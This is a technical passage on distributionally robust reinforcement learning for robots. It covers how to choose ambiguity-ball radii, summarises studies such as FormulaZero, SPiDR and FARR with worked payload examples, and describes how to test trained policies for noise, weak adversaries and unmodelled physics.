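The containment approach scales badly with the number of parameters when it uses Wasserstein balls. Measuring $n$ robots gives $n$ points in a $d$-dimensional parameter space. Even if the points are evenly spread, each represents a cell whose side is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, so the probability in a typical cell has to move about that far to reach its point. For three or more continuous parameters, the average $W_1$ distance between the sample and the true distribution falls at this rate as $n$ grows.

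With eight parameters, halving the radius takes $2^8=256$ times as many robots. Going from 30 robots to 30,000 shrinks the radius by a factor of only 2.4, compared with about 32 for a single parameter. A designer who requires containment with eight parameters will therefore need a ball that covers much of the permitted range, which makes training close to minimax.

As with KL, a bound on the average return does not require the ball to contain the true distribution. The payload example shows the difference even with only one parameter. The average $W_1$ distance between thirty random boxes and the full load is about 0.22 kg, so a ball that contains the true distribution with 95% confidence has to be larger than that. A bound on A's average has to allow for only $1.96\cdot4.87\approx9.5$ points of sampling error. The adversary can lower that average by 60 points per kilogram of radius, so a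 radius of 0.16 kg is enough, and B needs slightly less. The ranking of A and B changes at 0.214 kg, which lies between the two radii, so covering the true distribution and bounding the average return again select different policies.

The standard error of an average falls as $1/\sqrt n$ however many parameters there are, which suggests that the radius could shrink at the same rate. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy proved a version of this result for statistical estimation problems such as regression. They look for the smallest ball that contains some distribution under which the true best decision would be optimal, even if the true distribution lies outside the ball. Gao bounds the expected loss directly and shows that a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ is enough, apart from smaller error terms. Both results require the loss to vary in a controlled way with the data. A neural-network policy whose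 return drops suddenly when a box slips from the gripper may not meet this condition, so the faster rate is a reasonable guide for robots but is not guaranteed to hold.

### Changes expected at deployment

With 30,000 weighed boxes, the containment rule gives a KL radius of about 0.00016, and A's worst average is only half a point below its nominal one. This radius correctly accounts for sampling error, but it offers almost no protection if next year's boxes are heavier.

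For change, the engineer can name an alternative distribution and make the ball just large enough to include it. Suppose every box becomes 1 kg heavier, except that the 5 kg boxes are already at the rated load and stay as they are. The new proportions for 1 to 5 kg are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The KL divergence from $p_0$ is then

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1}\approx0.40.$$

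Under this heavier load, A averages 60 and B averages 69.3. In most balls of the required size, the adversary can do more damage than this load does, because the balls also contain every other distribution at the same distance.

| Distance | Radius needed | Worst average of A | Worst average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_\infty$ | 1 kg | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Chi-square | 0.85 | 58.4 | 68.8 |
| KL | 0.40 | 53.9 | 67.9 |
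| Total variation | 0.4 | 47.5 | 66.9 |
| $W_1$ | 0.9 kg | 41.3 | 65.3 |

The $W_\infty$ ball fits this change exactly, since it lets every box become up to 1 kg heavier and nothing more. The $W_1$ ball fits poorly because it permits an average increase of 0.9 kg in any form, and the adversary uses this to turn 65% of the load into 5 kg boxes. If the rated load were 6 kg and the 5 kg boxes also became heavier, no KL or chi-square ball would contain the new distribution. If the engineer is confident about the exact form of the change, no ball is needed, and ordinary domain randomization on the heavier load is simpler.

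Past changes can also suggest a radius. In *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020) use this approach for a one-step decision problem without a simulator. The problem is to decide which of several letters, if any, to send to a voter in Michigan to encourage voting. The reward is 1 if the person votes and 0 otherwise, minus a cost for the letter. They want a rule that works in a city without data, so they repeatedly hold out 20% of the cities and estimate the KL divergence between the data from those cities and the data from the rest. The estimate combines differences in voters' characteristics with differences in how similar voters respond. In 100 random splits, about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2.

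They then left out each of 101 cities in turn, trained on the others, and tested on the missing city. The 5th percentile of the reward across cities was −0.110 without robustness, −0.079 at a radius of 0.2, and −0.068 at 0.3. It did not improve at 0.4, where the learned rule sent almost no one a letter. The estimate of 0.2 was therefore in a useful range, although 0.3 protected the worst cities better. This may be partly because a group of twenty cities averages out local peculiarities, so it probably differs less from the rest than a single city does.

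An engineer could compare the loads of different months or warehouses in the same way, but small samples exaggerate the differences. Even if two months have identical true proportions, the estimated KL divergence between samples of $n_1$ and $n_2$ boxes averages roughly

$$\frac{k-1}{2}\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right).$$

For five bins and thirty boxes a month, this is 0.13. The engineer would conclude that the load changes enough to justify B even though the load had not changed at all. It is safer to subtract this amount from the estimates or to collect several hundred boxes a month.

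If both sampling error and change matter, their Wasserstein radii can be added. For example, if the old load is within 0.2 kg of the estimate and the new load is within 0.5 kg of the old one, the new load is within 0.7 kg of the estimate. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so the sum of two KL radii may be too small.

### The range of useful radii

A radius means little without the threshold at and above which the objective reduces to minimax training. In the payload example, this threshold is $\ln10\approx2.30$ for KL, 9 for chi-square, 0.9 for total variation and 2 kg for $W_1$. For $K$ equally likely simulators, it is $\ln K$ for KL and $K-1$ for chi-square.

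The reduction in A's average is far from proportional to the radius. A KL radius of 0.25 is about a tenth of 2.30, but it lowers A's average by 22 of the 73 points that the adversary could take away. For small radii, the reduction grows with the square root of the KL radius, so evenly spaced levels of robustness require unevenly spaced radii. If each radius is four times the last, as in 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, the first steps each roughly double the reduction.

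Some balls also have a smallest radius. In *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025) adapt a standard algorithm for problems with a finite list of actions. At every step, they place a ball around the next-state distribution, using the Sinkhorn distance. This distance adds a penalty to the Wasserstein transport cost for plans that tie the new position of each bit of probability closely to its old one. The penalty makes the problem smoother and easier to solve, but it also applies when nothing moves, so the distance from a distribution to itself is usually positive.

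If the radius is too small, the ball contains nothing, not even its own centre. For simulator parameters, the smallest radius that gives a nonempty ball would be

$$\varepsilon_{\min}=-\delta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_0}\Big[\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi'\sim\nu}\,e^{-d(\xi,\xi')/\delta}\Big],$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\nu$ is a reference distribution over the possible new settings. With $p_0$ as the reference, the five payloads require a radius of at least 0.15 kg for $\delta=0.1$ kg and 0.29 kg for $\delta=0.2$ kg. In the latter case, the radius of 0.214 kg at which A and B change places under $W_1$ would not be available.

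If the radius is too small, the ball is empty and has no worst distribution. The formula for the worst value then goes to infinity, which would ruin the training targets. Lu and colleagues estimate from samples whether the radius is large enough at each recorded transition. They start training only if more than 99.5% of a large set of transitions pass this check, and they then skip any that fail. They note that skipping can bias the result if transitions with bad outcomes fail more often. A Sinkhorn radius also cannot be compared directly with a Wasserstein radius in the same units, because part of the Sinkhorn radius only offsets the entropy penalty.

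### Training at several radii

Since the rules disagree and the size of future changes is a guess, it makes sense to train policies at several radii and compare them. For example, a designer could use KL radii of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, plus minimax training, with several random seeds for each. The designer then plots each policy's nominal return against its worst average return at one common radius. The radius has to be the same for every policy because a fixed policy's worst average return falls as the radius grows, so the objective values from training at different radii cannot show which policy is better.

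Blanchet and colleagues plot both kinds of curve for the voting data. The nominal value of their trained rules was almost the same for every training radius from 0 to 0.4. The worst value, evaluated at a radius of 0.2 for every rule, was poor for the non-robust rule, improved as the training radius increased, and levelled off beyond 0.2. In this case, there was no reason to choose a training radius much below 0.2.

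When robustness does involve a loss, they suggest treating it as an insurance premium. The decision-maker sets the largest acceptable loss, then takes the largest radius whose best worst-case value is within that amount of the best nominal value. They call the choice of radius "more a managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure". That seems right when the radius is meant to cover change, but less so when it is meant to cover sampling error.

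Their measure of the premium overstates the actual loss. At a KL radius of 0.158, the highest worst-case average in the payload example is B's 69.9, which is 13.1 points below A's nominal 83. But if nothing changes in the warehouse, B averages 72.9, so choosing B over A loses 10.1 points. It is simpler to set the budget in terms of this nominal loss, which the plot shows directly. If A and B are the only choices, any budget below 10.1 points then leaves only A.

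Adding policy C, which estimates the weight, makes the exact radius much less important. C has the highest nominal average of the three policies and a worst average of 77.1 at a radius of 0.158. B's worst average overtakes C's only at a radius of about 0.98. The containment rule, the one-degree rule and the heavier load all lead to choosing C. An engineer who can't decide between two radii should therefore try a policy with memory before refining the statistics.

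### FormulaZero: six radii on a race track

The most informative test of different radii comes from *FormulaZero* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020), which presents a planner for one-tenth-scale cars racing an opponent whose strategy is unknown. The uncertain quantity is the type of opponent rather than a physical parameter, but the inner problem is the same as for a finite list of simulators.

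They first created a population of fast and varied drivers in simulation by letting cars race against copies of themselves, then picked ten that differed strongly from one another. During a race, the car assigns a probability to each of these ten types, and this belief serves as the nominal distribution. The planner generates several short trajectories and computes the cost of each against eight types drawn at random from the belief. For each trajectory, it then finds the worst weighting of the eight costs in a chi-square ball, and it follows the trajectory with the lowest worst-case cost. The car's own computer has to do all this within about a tenth of a second.

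Sinha and colleagues tested six radii, each in 400 simulated two-lap races, 40 against each of the ten opponents. They report the radius divided by the number of samples, from 0.001 to 1, so the radius itself runs from 0.008 to 8. The chi-square divergence from equal weights on eight samples is at most 7, which it reaches when one sample has all the weight. A radius of 8 therefore allows every weighting, and the planner minimizes the highest of the eight costs. The second column of the table, calculated from the definition of the ball, shows how close the other radii come to this.

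| Radius $\rho$ | Most weight possible on one sample | Near-collisions | Races won, fixed belief | Races won, updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 15% | 7.9% | 59.3% | 58.8% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 6.5% | 59.3% | 60.0% |
| 1.6 | 54% | 4.8% | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| 3.2 | 72% | 5.4% | 50.3% | 57.3% |
| 6 | 94% | 5.5% | 51.3% | 59.3% |
| 8 | 100% | 5.8% | 49.8% | 59.0% |

The near-collision column gives the share of measurements in which the cars were less than half a second from colliding, in races where both cars used the same radius and neither updated its belief. The rate fell from 7.9% to 4.8% as the radius rose to 1.6, then rose slightly. The standard errors are 0.65 to 0.9 percentage points, so the later rise may be chance, but there is no sign that a radius above 1.6 made the cars safer. Sinha and colleagues fit a steadily falling curve to the six values, which hides the fact that the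 measured rate stopped falling at 1.6.

With a fixed belief, the car's win rate fell from 59% to about 50% at the larger radii, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Raising the radius from 1.6 to 8 lowered the win rate by about four more points without measurably improving safety. Among these six radii, 1.6 is therefore the largest one could justify for a car that cannot learn about its opponent.

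Belief updates prevented most of the loss in win rate from larger radii. After each observation, the planner raises the probability of the types whose behaviour resembles the opponent's. In simulation, the planner took about 15 seconds to identify the opponent. With updates, the win rate was between 57% and 60% at every radius, and the gain over a fixed belief was statistically significant at the four largest radii. The radius stays the same, but the ball has less effect as the belief narrows, because the adversary's effect depends on how much the costs vary between the opponents the planner considers likely. If all eight samples are the same type, reweighting them changes nothing, even at a radius of 8.

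This is a strong argument for updating the belief, but it doesn't show how much of the added safety remains with updates. The near-collision rates come from races without updates, and Sinha and colleagues say that updates make the car more aggressive as it learns. A car that has identified its opponent has less reason to be careful, so the same radius may lead to more near-collisions than the table shows.

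They also raced against two hand-programmed opponents that were not in the population, with 180 simulated races for each condition. At the largest radius, belief updates raised the win rate from 48% to 72% against one opponent and from 57% to 74% against the other. At the smallest radius, the gains were 5 and 10 points, and neither was statistically significant. With updates, the robust car did better than the non-robust car against both opponents. Sinha and colleagues suggest that keeping some caution helps when no known type fits the opponent, but two opponents are too few to establish that.

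The hardware test was much smaller, with races between only one pair of drivers from the population. The car could still identify its opponent, but it needed about four times as many observations as in simulation. The paper attributes the delay to errors in the cars' estimated positions and to glass and metal surfaces that disturb the laser scanner. The hardware test didn't include races against the two hand-programmed drivers or compare radii, so only simulation supports the trade-off in the table.

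### Changing the radius during training

Using a large radius from the start can prevent a policy from learning anything, much as EPOpt was unstable when it trained on the worst tenth from the beginning. One remedy is to start with a small radius and increase it during training. The worst average never rises with the radius, so a learner that maximizes it over both the policy and the radius will set the radius to zero. Every method that chooses the radius automatically therefore needs something besides this objective to increase it.

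In the method of Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, this is a target that the designer sets by hand. After each round of training, the radius changes by

$$\rho_{t+1}=\rho_t+s\Big[\,2c\,(\rho_{\text{target}}-\rho_t)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\lambda_t\Big],$$

where $s$ is a step size, $c$ is the strength of the pull towards the target, and $\bar\lambda_t$ is the average multiplier of the KL constraint, the quantity $1/\beta$ in the reweighting formula. The last term is the rate at which the worst-case return falls as the radius grows. If more robustness would currently cost the policy a lot, the radius grows slowly or shrinks. A neural network estimates the multiplier for each state and action, so the schedule takes little extra computation.

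The radius stops changing when the two terms in the brackets balance, which happens below the target:

$$\rho_{\text{target}}-\rho=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\bar\lambda}{2c}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor in front is 99, so the gap can be large unless $c$ is much larger than the multiplier. The gap also depends on the scale of the rewards, as does the effect of a fixed $\beta$. A designer who uses this schedule should record the final radius, because the policy may not have trained at the target.

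The multiplier is also an awkward signal at the start because, for a small ball, it grows as the radius shrinks. For policy A and a single KL ball over payloads, it is about 99 points per unit of radius at $\rho=0.05$ and about 600 at $\rho=0.001$. The rule therefore slows the radius's growth most when the radius is smallest, regardless of what the policy has learned, and an exact version that started near zero could get stuck there.

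Satheesh and colleagues tested the schedule on four simulated MuJoCo robots with three learning algorithms and five random seeds. The target was a KL radius of 1 at every state and action. With $\gamma=0.99$, this allows a discounted total of 100 over an episode. In the tests, they added sensor noise, replaced some actions with random ones, or rescaled each physical parameter by up to 50% at the start of an episode. The schedule had the best or second-best return in 154 of 180 combinations, and its return averaged 24.1% higher than the next best method's.

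For HalfCheetah with PPO and the largest parameter changes, the average returns were 935 with the schedule, 478 with a fixed radius of 1, 386 without robustness, and 134 when the radius rose linearly from 0 to 1. For Hopper with PPO and parameter changes of up to 10%, the fixed radius halved the return, from 1,083 without robustness to 529, which suggests that a radius of 1 was far too large for that task. For Hopper with the algorithm DDPG, drawing a random radius between 0 and 1 during training gave higher returns than the schedule at all five levels of parameter change.

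The comparison is biased towards the schedule because the fixed radius was set to the target value, not chosen as the best of several. A smaller fixed radius might have closed much of the gap. The method that the paper calls domain randomization randomizes the radius, so the paper has no comparison with randomized physics.

It is also unclear what the radius controlled. The standard MuJoCo robots are deterministic, so the KL ball for each state and action contains only one outcome, whatever its radius. Solving the inner problem exactly would therefore give the same policy for every schedule. The differences must come from how the algorithm approximates that problem or from side effects on training. For uncertain simulator parameters, it would be more sensible to gradually enlarge a ball over settings, where the radius has a clear meaning.

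### Predicting the radius from data

A fixed radius may be too large on quiet days and too small on unusual ones. In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trains a neural network to predict a suitable Wasserstein radius from current conditions. Guo applies this to choosing a portfolio of 20 stocks each day, without a simulator or reinforcement learning. But a warehouse robot could similarly use a larger radius in the weeks before Christmas.

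A second network forecasts several possible returns for the next day, which form the centre of the ball. The radius network learns mainly from the forecast errors. Its loss penalizes an error above the radius nine times as heavily as one the same distance below it, so this part of the loss is lowest when 90% of errors fall below the radius. Other terms keep the radius small and steady and reward good investment decisions.

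On 515 test days, the learned radius averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius tuned on earlier data. The annualized return was 26.3% with the learned radius and 27.5% with the fixed one, and the worst monthly losses were 7.0% and 7.1%, respectively. Letting the radius vary did not clearly improve the decisions. The smaller average radius, which Guo counts as an advantage, matters only if it leads to better returns or lower losses.

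The learned radius was also smaller than intended, covering only 75.5% of forecast errors instead of the target 90%. Guo suggests correcting this afterwards with conformal calibration, which enlarges the radius until it covers the desired share of a separate set of past errors. Even then, 90% coverage would mean that single outcomes fall within the radius of the average forecast 90% of the time, not that the ball contains the true distribution that often.

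When Guo removed the term that compares the radius with the forecast errors, the radius fell to 1, every error exceeded it, and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year. Removing the term that rewards good decisions hardly changed the result. The useful information about the radius came from comparing forecasts with outcomes, which for a robot requires measurements from deployment.

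## Checking the trained policy and recognizing what went wrong

Training ends with an estimate of the policy's worst average return, but the adversary found it using noisy returns and a limited search. A separate test can use far more simulation per setting because the policy no longer changes. The two estimates often differ, and the direction of the difference helps identify the fault.

### The test in order

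1. Freeze the policy. Save the network together with the statistics that normalize its observations, and switch off exploration noise if the robot will run without it.
2. Draw fresh settings and estimate $J(\pi,\xi)$ at each from many episodes.
3. Solve the inner problem again with these estimates, at the training radius but to a tighter tolerance. For a Wasserstein ball, start the search from several points.
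4. Train a policy with plain domain randomization on the same amount of simulation, and take it through steps 1 to 3.
5. Test both policies on distributions that played no part in training, then on the robot.

The checkpoint should be chosen before step 1, using settings reserved for that choice. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.7 points too high on average.

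Testing on new settings matters because the worst case may lie between the ones used in training. An arm may be steady with 4 kg and 5 kg boxes but shake with a 4.6 kg box. Kim and Sreenath raise this objection to methods that search a finite set of simulators, though their own ensemble is also finite.

The equal simulation budget in step 4 includes the inner search. A learner that runs eight extra settings per update to estimate a gradient uses nine times as much simulation as domain randomization, so the randomized policy should get nine times as many episodes. Both methods also need several training runs because scores vary with the random seed. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports normalized worst-case scores for domain randomization of −0.43 ± 0.96 on one version of Ant and 0.66 ± 0.30 on one of HalfCheetah. If two methods each have a standard deviation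 of 0.96 over ten runs, the difference between their mean scores has a standard error of 0.43, so a lead of half a point is weak evidence that one is better.

A weak baseline can also make the robust method look good. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), a domain-randomized HalfCheetah policy did worse than adversarially trained ones on the validation set, even though it had trained on that same set. With a better choice of randomized parameters, domain randomization was the most robust method.

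One of the held-out distributions should lie inside the ball, where the guarantee can be tested. Under the heavier load used earlier to discuss the radius, B averages 69.3, and the guaranteed minimum for the smallest KL ball containing that load is 67.9. A result clearly below 67.9 would mean that the computed worst-case average was wrong. Other held-out distributions should lie outside the ball. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* also recommends testing new sensor conditions and delays.

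Hardware trials usually repeat episodes on one robot, so the engineer has to choose which settings to test. Ten trials with a 3 kg box don't show how the policy handles 5 kg boxes. A sensible order is to test the nominal payload first, then the payload that step 3 upweighted the most. After ten trials without a dropped box, the 95% upper confidence limit on the drop rate is still 26%, and getting it below 5% takes 59 trials without a drop.

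| What the test shows | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The worst average rises with more episodes per setting | Noise in the returns | More episodes, and separate ones for choosing the weights |
| A few settings hold most of the weight | Large radius or one extreme setting | Rerun those settings, then reduce the radius if necessary |
| The recomputed worst average is below the reported one | Weak training adversary | More settings or more starting points for the search |
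| A policy trained only at one setting still fails there | Impossible setting | Remove it, or train on regret |
| Nominal return falls and held-out returns do not rise | Excess caution | Smaller radius, or a policy with memory |
| Hardware falls short at a known setting | Missing physics | Model the effect, then randomize it |
| Average cost is within the limit but some settings exceed it | Averaging over robots | A limit at every setting |

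### Noise that looks like fragility

Suppose a policy's true return is 80 at each of 100 settings, and single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 10. The worst tenth of the estimates averages about 62.5 with one episode per setting and about 76.5 with 25. The policy is equally good everywhere, so the whole shortfall comes from noise. The estimated worst-case average over a KL ball of radius 0.25 is also too low, but by less. It is about 72.9 with one episode per setting and 78.6 with 25.

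Zhu, Liu and Zhou (2015) analyse this kind of two-level estimate in *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty*. They draw parameter values, average $M$ simulations at each, and take CVaR over the averages. The noise in each average shrinks as $1/\sqrt M$, so drawing more parameter values without increasing $M$ does not remove the resulting error.

Noise can reverse a ranking because it affects the estimates for steady policies most. For a chi-square ball of radius 0.25, the exact worst averages are 69.7 for A and 70.7 for B. If the engineer tests many boxes with one episode each, noise adds 100 to both variances, raising A's from 711 to 811 and B's from 20 to 120. The estimated worst averages are then about 68.8 for A and 67.4 for B, so A incorrectly ranks higher. With 25 episodes per box, the estimates are 69.6 and 70.5, which restores the correct order.

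If the variance of the estimates across settings is no larger than the variance within a setting divided by $M$, there is no evidence that the policy is fragile.

For a more precise answer, the engineer can use half of the episodes to choose the worst weights and the other half to compute the average return under those weights. This split estimate is too high on average, because weights chosen from noisy returns can't lower the expected return more than the truly worst weights do. Using the same episodes for both steps makes the estimate too low on average. If the two estimates are close, there are enough episodes. In the example with 100 equal settings, the split estimate averages exactly 80. The direction of the error is harder to predict for percentiles. *Sequential Design and Spatial Modeling for Portfolio Tail Risk Measurement* (2017) cites work showing that it depends on details of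 the distribution.

The engineer can run a few episodes at every setting and then run the rest at settings near the bottom of the list, much as the adaptive methods for CVaR cited in *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) do. A regression model of the return, like the one for the Wasserstein search, can also help. According to *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020), Liu and Staum reduced the squared error of a CVaR estimate by orders of magnitude this way, with the same simulation budget. But a smooth regression may miss the payload at which a gripper suddenly slips, so the settings with the lowest predicted returns still need fresh episodes.

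### Weight on a handful of settings

For $K$ settings drawn from $p_0$ with equal starting weights, $1/\sum_k q_k^2$ is the effective number of settings. It equals $K$ when the weights are equal and 1 when a single setting has all the weight. Suppose one of 100 settings is catastrophic and the others are about equally good. A KL ball of radius 0.25 lets the adversary raise the catastrophic setting's weight from 1% to 14%, which reduces the effective number to 37.

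Kim and Sreenath log the entropy of their weights, but when the starting weights are equal, entropy cannot be used to detect a collapse. It always equals $\ln K$ minus the KL divergence from the starting weights, so it is the same for every set of weights whose divergence equals the radius. In the example, the exponential of the entropy is 78 whether one setting gained all the extra weight or thirty shared it.

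When the nominal probabilities on a fixed list are unequal, $1/\sum_k q_k^2$ can be misleading, since it can rise as the adversary moves away from them. For policy A at a KL radius of 0.05, it rises from 3.8 to 4.2 because the adversary takes weight from the common 3 kg boxes. A better measure is $1/(1+\chi^2)$, the effective fraction of episodes that remain useful after reweighting.

A large radius can cause a collapse by itself. If the adversary uses all of a KL radius $\rho$, the effective number of simulators is at most $Ke^{-\rho}$, which is 2.2 for 16 simulators and a radius of 2. A smaller radius or a larger ensemble fixes this. At a moderate radius, the engineer should rerun the settings with the most weight. If their returns rise to the level of the others, the cause was noise. If they stay low, the engineer should train a policy at one of those settings alone to see whether the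 task is possible there. If it is, the policy has a real weakness at those settings, and training should include more settings nearby.

Logging which settings gain weight during training also helps. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an inverted pendulum experiment in which a greedy adversary quickly chose a small mass and never changed it. If the policy has improved at the adversary's chosen setting and the adversary still does not switch, the search is probably stuck, and the learner should restart it from a different setting.

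### An adversary that was too weak

Suppose the worst average logged during training for policy A was 70 at a KL radius of 0.158. The exact value is 65.7, so the policy is less robust than it appeared. Noise also lowers the recomputed value, so the logged value should be compared with the split estimate, which errs on the high side. If the logged value exceeds even the split estimate, the adversary was too weak.

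Solving the inner problem again on the training settings helps find the cause. If the value falls there too, the search stopped too early or used outdated returns. The remedy is a tighter tolerance, more frequent updates or more starting points. If the value falls only on fresh settings, the training batches missed the bad ones, and the learner needs larger batches or more samples from the difficult region. In either case, training should continue with the bad settings the test found, and the policy should then be tested again on new settings.

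### Settings that no policy can solve

If some settings are impossible, the adversary gives them as much weight as the ball allows. Their episodes then fill the batch without teaching the policy anything useful. Lanier and colleagues propose feasible adversarial robust reinforcement learning (FARR) for this problem. The designer chooses the lowest return $\tau$ that counts as success, and a setting is feasible if some policy can reach it. The adversary then works with a modified return:

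$$J_\tau(\pi,\xi)=\begin{cases}J(\pi,\xi) & \text{if } \max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\xi)\ge\tau,\\ C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$C$ is a large positive number, so an adversary that minimizes the return avoids infeasible settings. In the cabinet example, with $\tau=1$ and $C=500$, the adversary stops using the locked cabinet and hides the bowl in the cabinet that is hard to reach but can be opened. The robot's best response is then to try every time.

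Nobody knows in advance which settings are feasible, so FARR trains a specialist policy at each setting it considers. In each iteration, it adds three random settings with their specialists and one new policy trained against the current adversary. It then computes the best mixture of policies and the worst mixture of settings found so far. Random search for settings would scale poorly to many parameters, and Lanier and colleagues acknowledge it as a limitation.

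The experiments compared FARR with minimax training, domain randomization and regret-based training, scoring each by its worst return over feasible settings. In a grid world, a robot had to find a hidden goal on a small platform surrounded by lava. It lost 1 point for each step and 15 for stepping into lava, which ended the episode. The adversary could also put the goal in the lava. Under minimax training, the robot learned to jump straight into the lava instead of losing points on a search. Domain randomization led to the same behaviour, because most of the possible goals were in the lava. FARR had the best worst-case return.

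The other tests used HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with an adversary that chose the distribution of random pushes against the torso. Minimax training failed in every test because the adversary made progress almost impossible. Domain randomization and regret-based training worked adequately in some cases, including Hopper at the highest of three thresholds, but only FARR did well at all thresholds.

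With a divergence ball, the designer can get the same effect by setting $p_0$ to zero at infeasible settings and rescaling the rest. The choice of threshold matters because it can remove settings that the policy will still face in use. If A and B were the best available policies, a threshold of 65 would remove the 5 kg boxes, where B earns 60, although the warehouse would still receive them. FARR also wrongly removes a setting when a specialist fails there only because it needed more training.

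Regret avoids the threshold by measuring how far a policy falls short of the best achievable return at each setting:

$$R(\pi,\xi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\xi)-J(\pi,\xi).$$

At an impossible setting where all policies do equally badly, the regret is zero, so the adversary gains nothing by moving probability there. Suppose again that A and B are the best available policies. As the box mass increases from 1 to 5 kg, A's regret is 0, 0, 0, 2 and 50 points, and B's is 25, 25, 20, 0 and 0. Under $p_0$, the average regret is 5.4 for A and 15.5 for B. With total variation, B has a lower worst-case average regret than A only if the adversary can move more than 0.36 of the probability. When the policies are compared by returns, that threshold is 0.135. With regret, the adversary can also hurt B by making the boxes lighter, because B handles light boxes too slowly.

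Regret therefore measures something different from the original objective, and a policy with low regret can still have a poor return. Regret also compares the policy with a specialist trained for exactly this parameter setting, which may be unfair when the robot cannot observe the parameter.

Both methods take a lot of compute because they require training specialists. To map the feasible settings for their evaluation, Lanier and colleagues trained seven policies at each point of an 11 by 11 grid, or 847 policies per robot, for only two parameters. An engineer who suspects that a setting is impossible can avoid most of this work by training specialists only at the few settings with the most weight.

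### Excess caution

A robust policy usually gives up some nominal return, so a lower nominal return is a fault only when the policy gains nothing on held-out settings. Suppose that 5 kg boxes make up 15% of the load in the worst month on record, replacing the lightest boxes. A averages 78.5 in that month and B averages 72.2, so B does worse than A in every month the engineer has seen. The engineer would then need a reason from outside the data to choose B, such as a contract with a customer who ships heavy goods.

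If there is no such reason, the designer should first try a smaller radius from the sweep. If the policy is still cautious at small radii, the nominal distribution may be too wide. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* advises measuring the important dynamics first, then randomizing only what remains uncertain, with plausible dependencies between parameters. The caution may also come from a policy without memory, or from an adversary that changes a parameter at every step when the real one is constant.

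### Errors that no parameter can reproduce

A ball over simulator parameters covers only errors that some parameter value can reproduce. The clearest way to find other errors is to test the policy on hardware at a known setting. Suppose the simulator predicts that A will average a return of 95 with a 3 kg box, with a standard deviation of 10 between episodes. If 16 hardware attempts with a box of exactly 3 kg average 80, the gap is six standard errors. No change in the payload distribution can explain this gap, because the payload is known.

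Motors and delays are common causes. According to the same lecture notes, an electric motor usually delivers less torque at high speed, so a policy trained in a simulator that allows full torque at every speed can learn motions the robot cannot perform. Many simulators also pause while the policy computes its next action, but the real robot keeps moving. A policy that runs at 10 to 50 Hz acts every 20 to 100 ms, and a missed deadline delays the command further. Filters that smooth sensor readings add more lag, so the simulator needs the same filters.

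Once the engineer has measured such an effect and built it into the simulator, its size can become another parameter in $\xi$, and the ball then covers it. Widening the ranges of existing parameters is a poor substitute. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated race car trained on a simple bicycle model and tested in a second simulator with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. The policy trained with domain randomization exceeded the limit on safety costs, even when the researchers widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. A second simulator with richer physics is therefore a useful test before hardware, although it may share some of the first one's errors.

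### Limits on safety costs

Safety requirements often limit a quantity such as the number of collisions per episode. A policy can keep the average within the limit under every distribution in the ball and still exceed the limit on some robots. Suppose a policy drops half of the 5 kg boxes and no others, and 5 kg boxes make up at most 20% of the boxes in any distribution in the ball. The drop rate is then at most 10% under every distribution in the ball, but a robot that carries only 5 kg boxes drops half of them.

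If each robot has to meet the cost limit, the designer should impose it at every permitted parameter setting, as in minimax training. The designer can still optimize the return against the worst distribution in a ball. If only the average cost has to meet the limit, the designer still has to solve a separate inner problem for the cost, because the distribution with the highest cost may not be the one with the lowest return.

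The simulated cost may also be wrong at every parameter setting. *SPiDR* gives an example with two actions. In all the simulators, action 1 leads to a rewarding but costly state with probability $0.5+\epsilon$ and action 2 with probability 0.5. On the real system, both probabilities are higher by $\epsilon$. If the limit allows exactly $0.5+\epsilon$, a policy trained with domain randomization takes action 1 because it earns more, and breaks the limit on the real system. An adversary that reweights the simulators would not change this choice, because they are all identical.

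SPiDR, the method, adds a margin for such errors to the cost. It rests on a bound for the real cost:

$$\text{real cost}\ \le\ \text{average simulated cost}+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(P_\xi,P_{\text{real}})\big].$$

$L$ limits how fast the expected future cost can change with the state, and the expectation is over the simulators and the states and actions the policy visits in them. Nobody can compute the distance to the real dynamics in advance, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators instead. At every step, it runs several simulators with different parameters from the same state and action, sums the variances of the next state's coordinates, multiplies the sum by a penalty weight, and adds the result to the cost. The policy learns to avoid states where small differences in physics matter, such as when a quadruped is about to stumble. In three simulated tasks,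 eight simulators per step were enough to stay within the limit, and using up to 32 lengthened training only slightly.

The real average cost stays within the limit if the penalty is at least as large as the second term of the bound. To show that disagreement among the simulators can provide such a penalty, As and colleagues assume, among other things, that the real next-state distribution is within a small KL divergence of the simulators' average. This divergence is infinite if the real robot can reach a next state that none of the simulators can produce. The guarantee therefore does not cover many of the errors that a ball over parameters also misses. Even so, SPiDR was the only method that met the limit in the test with tyre forces.

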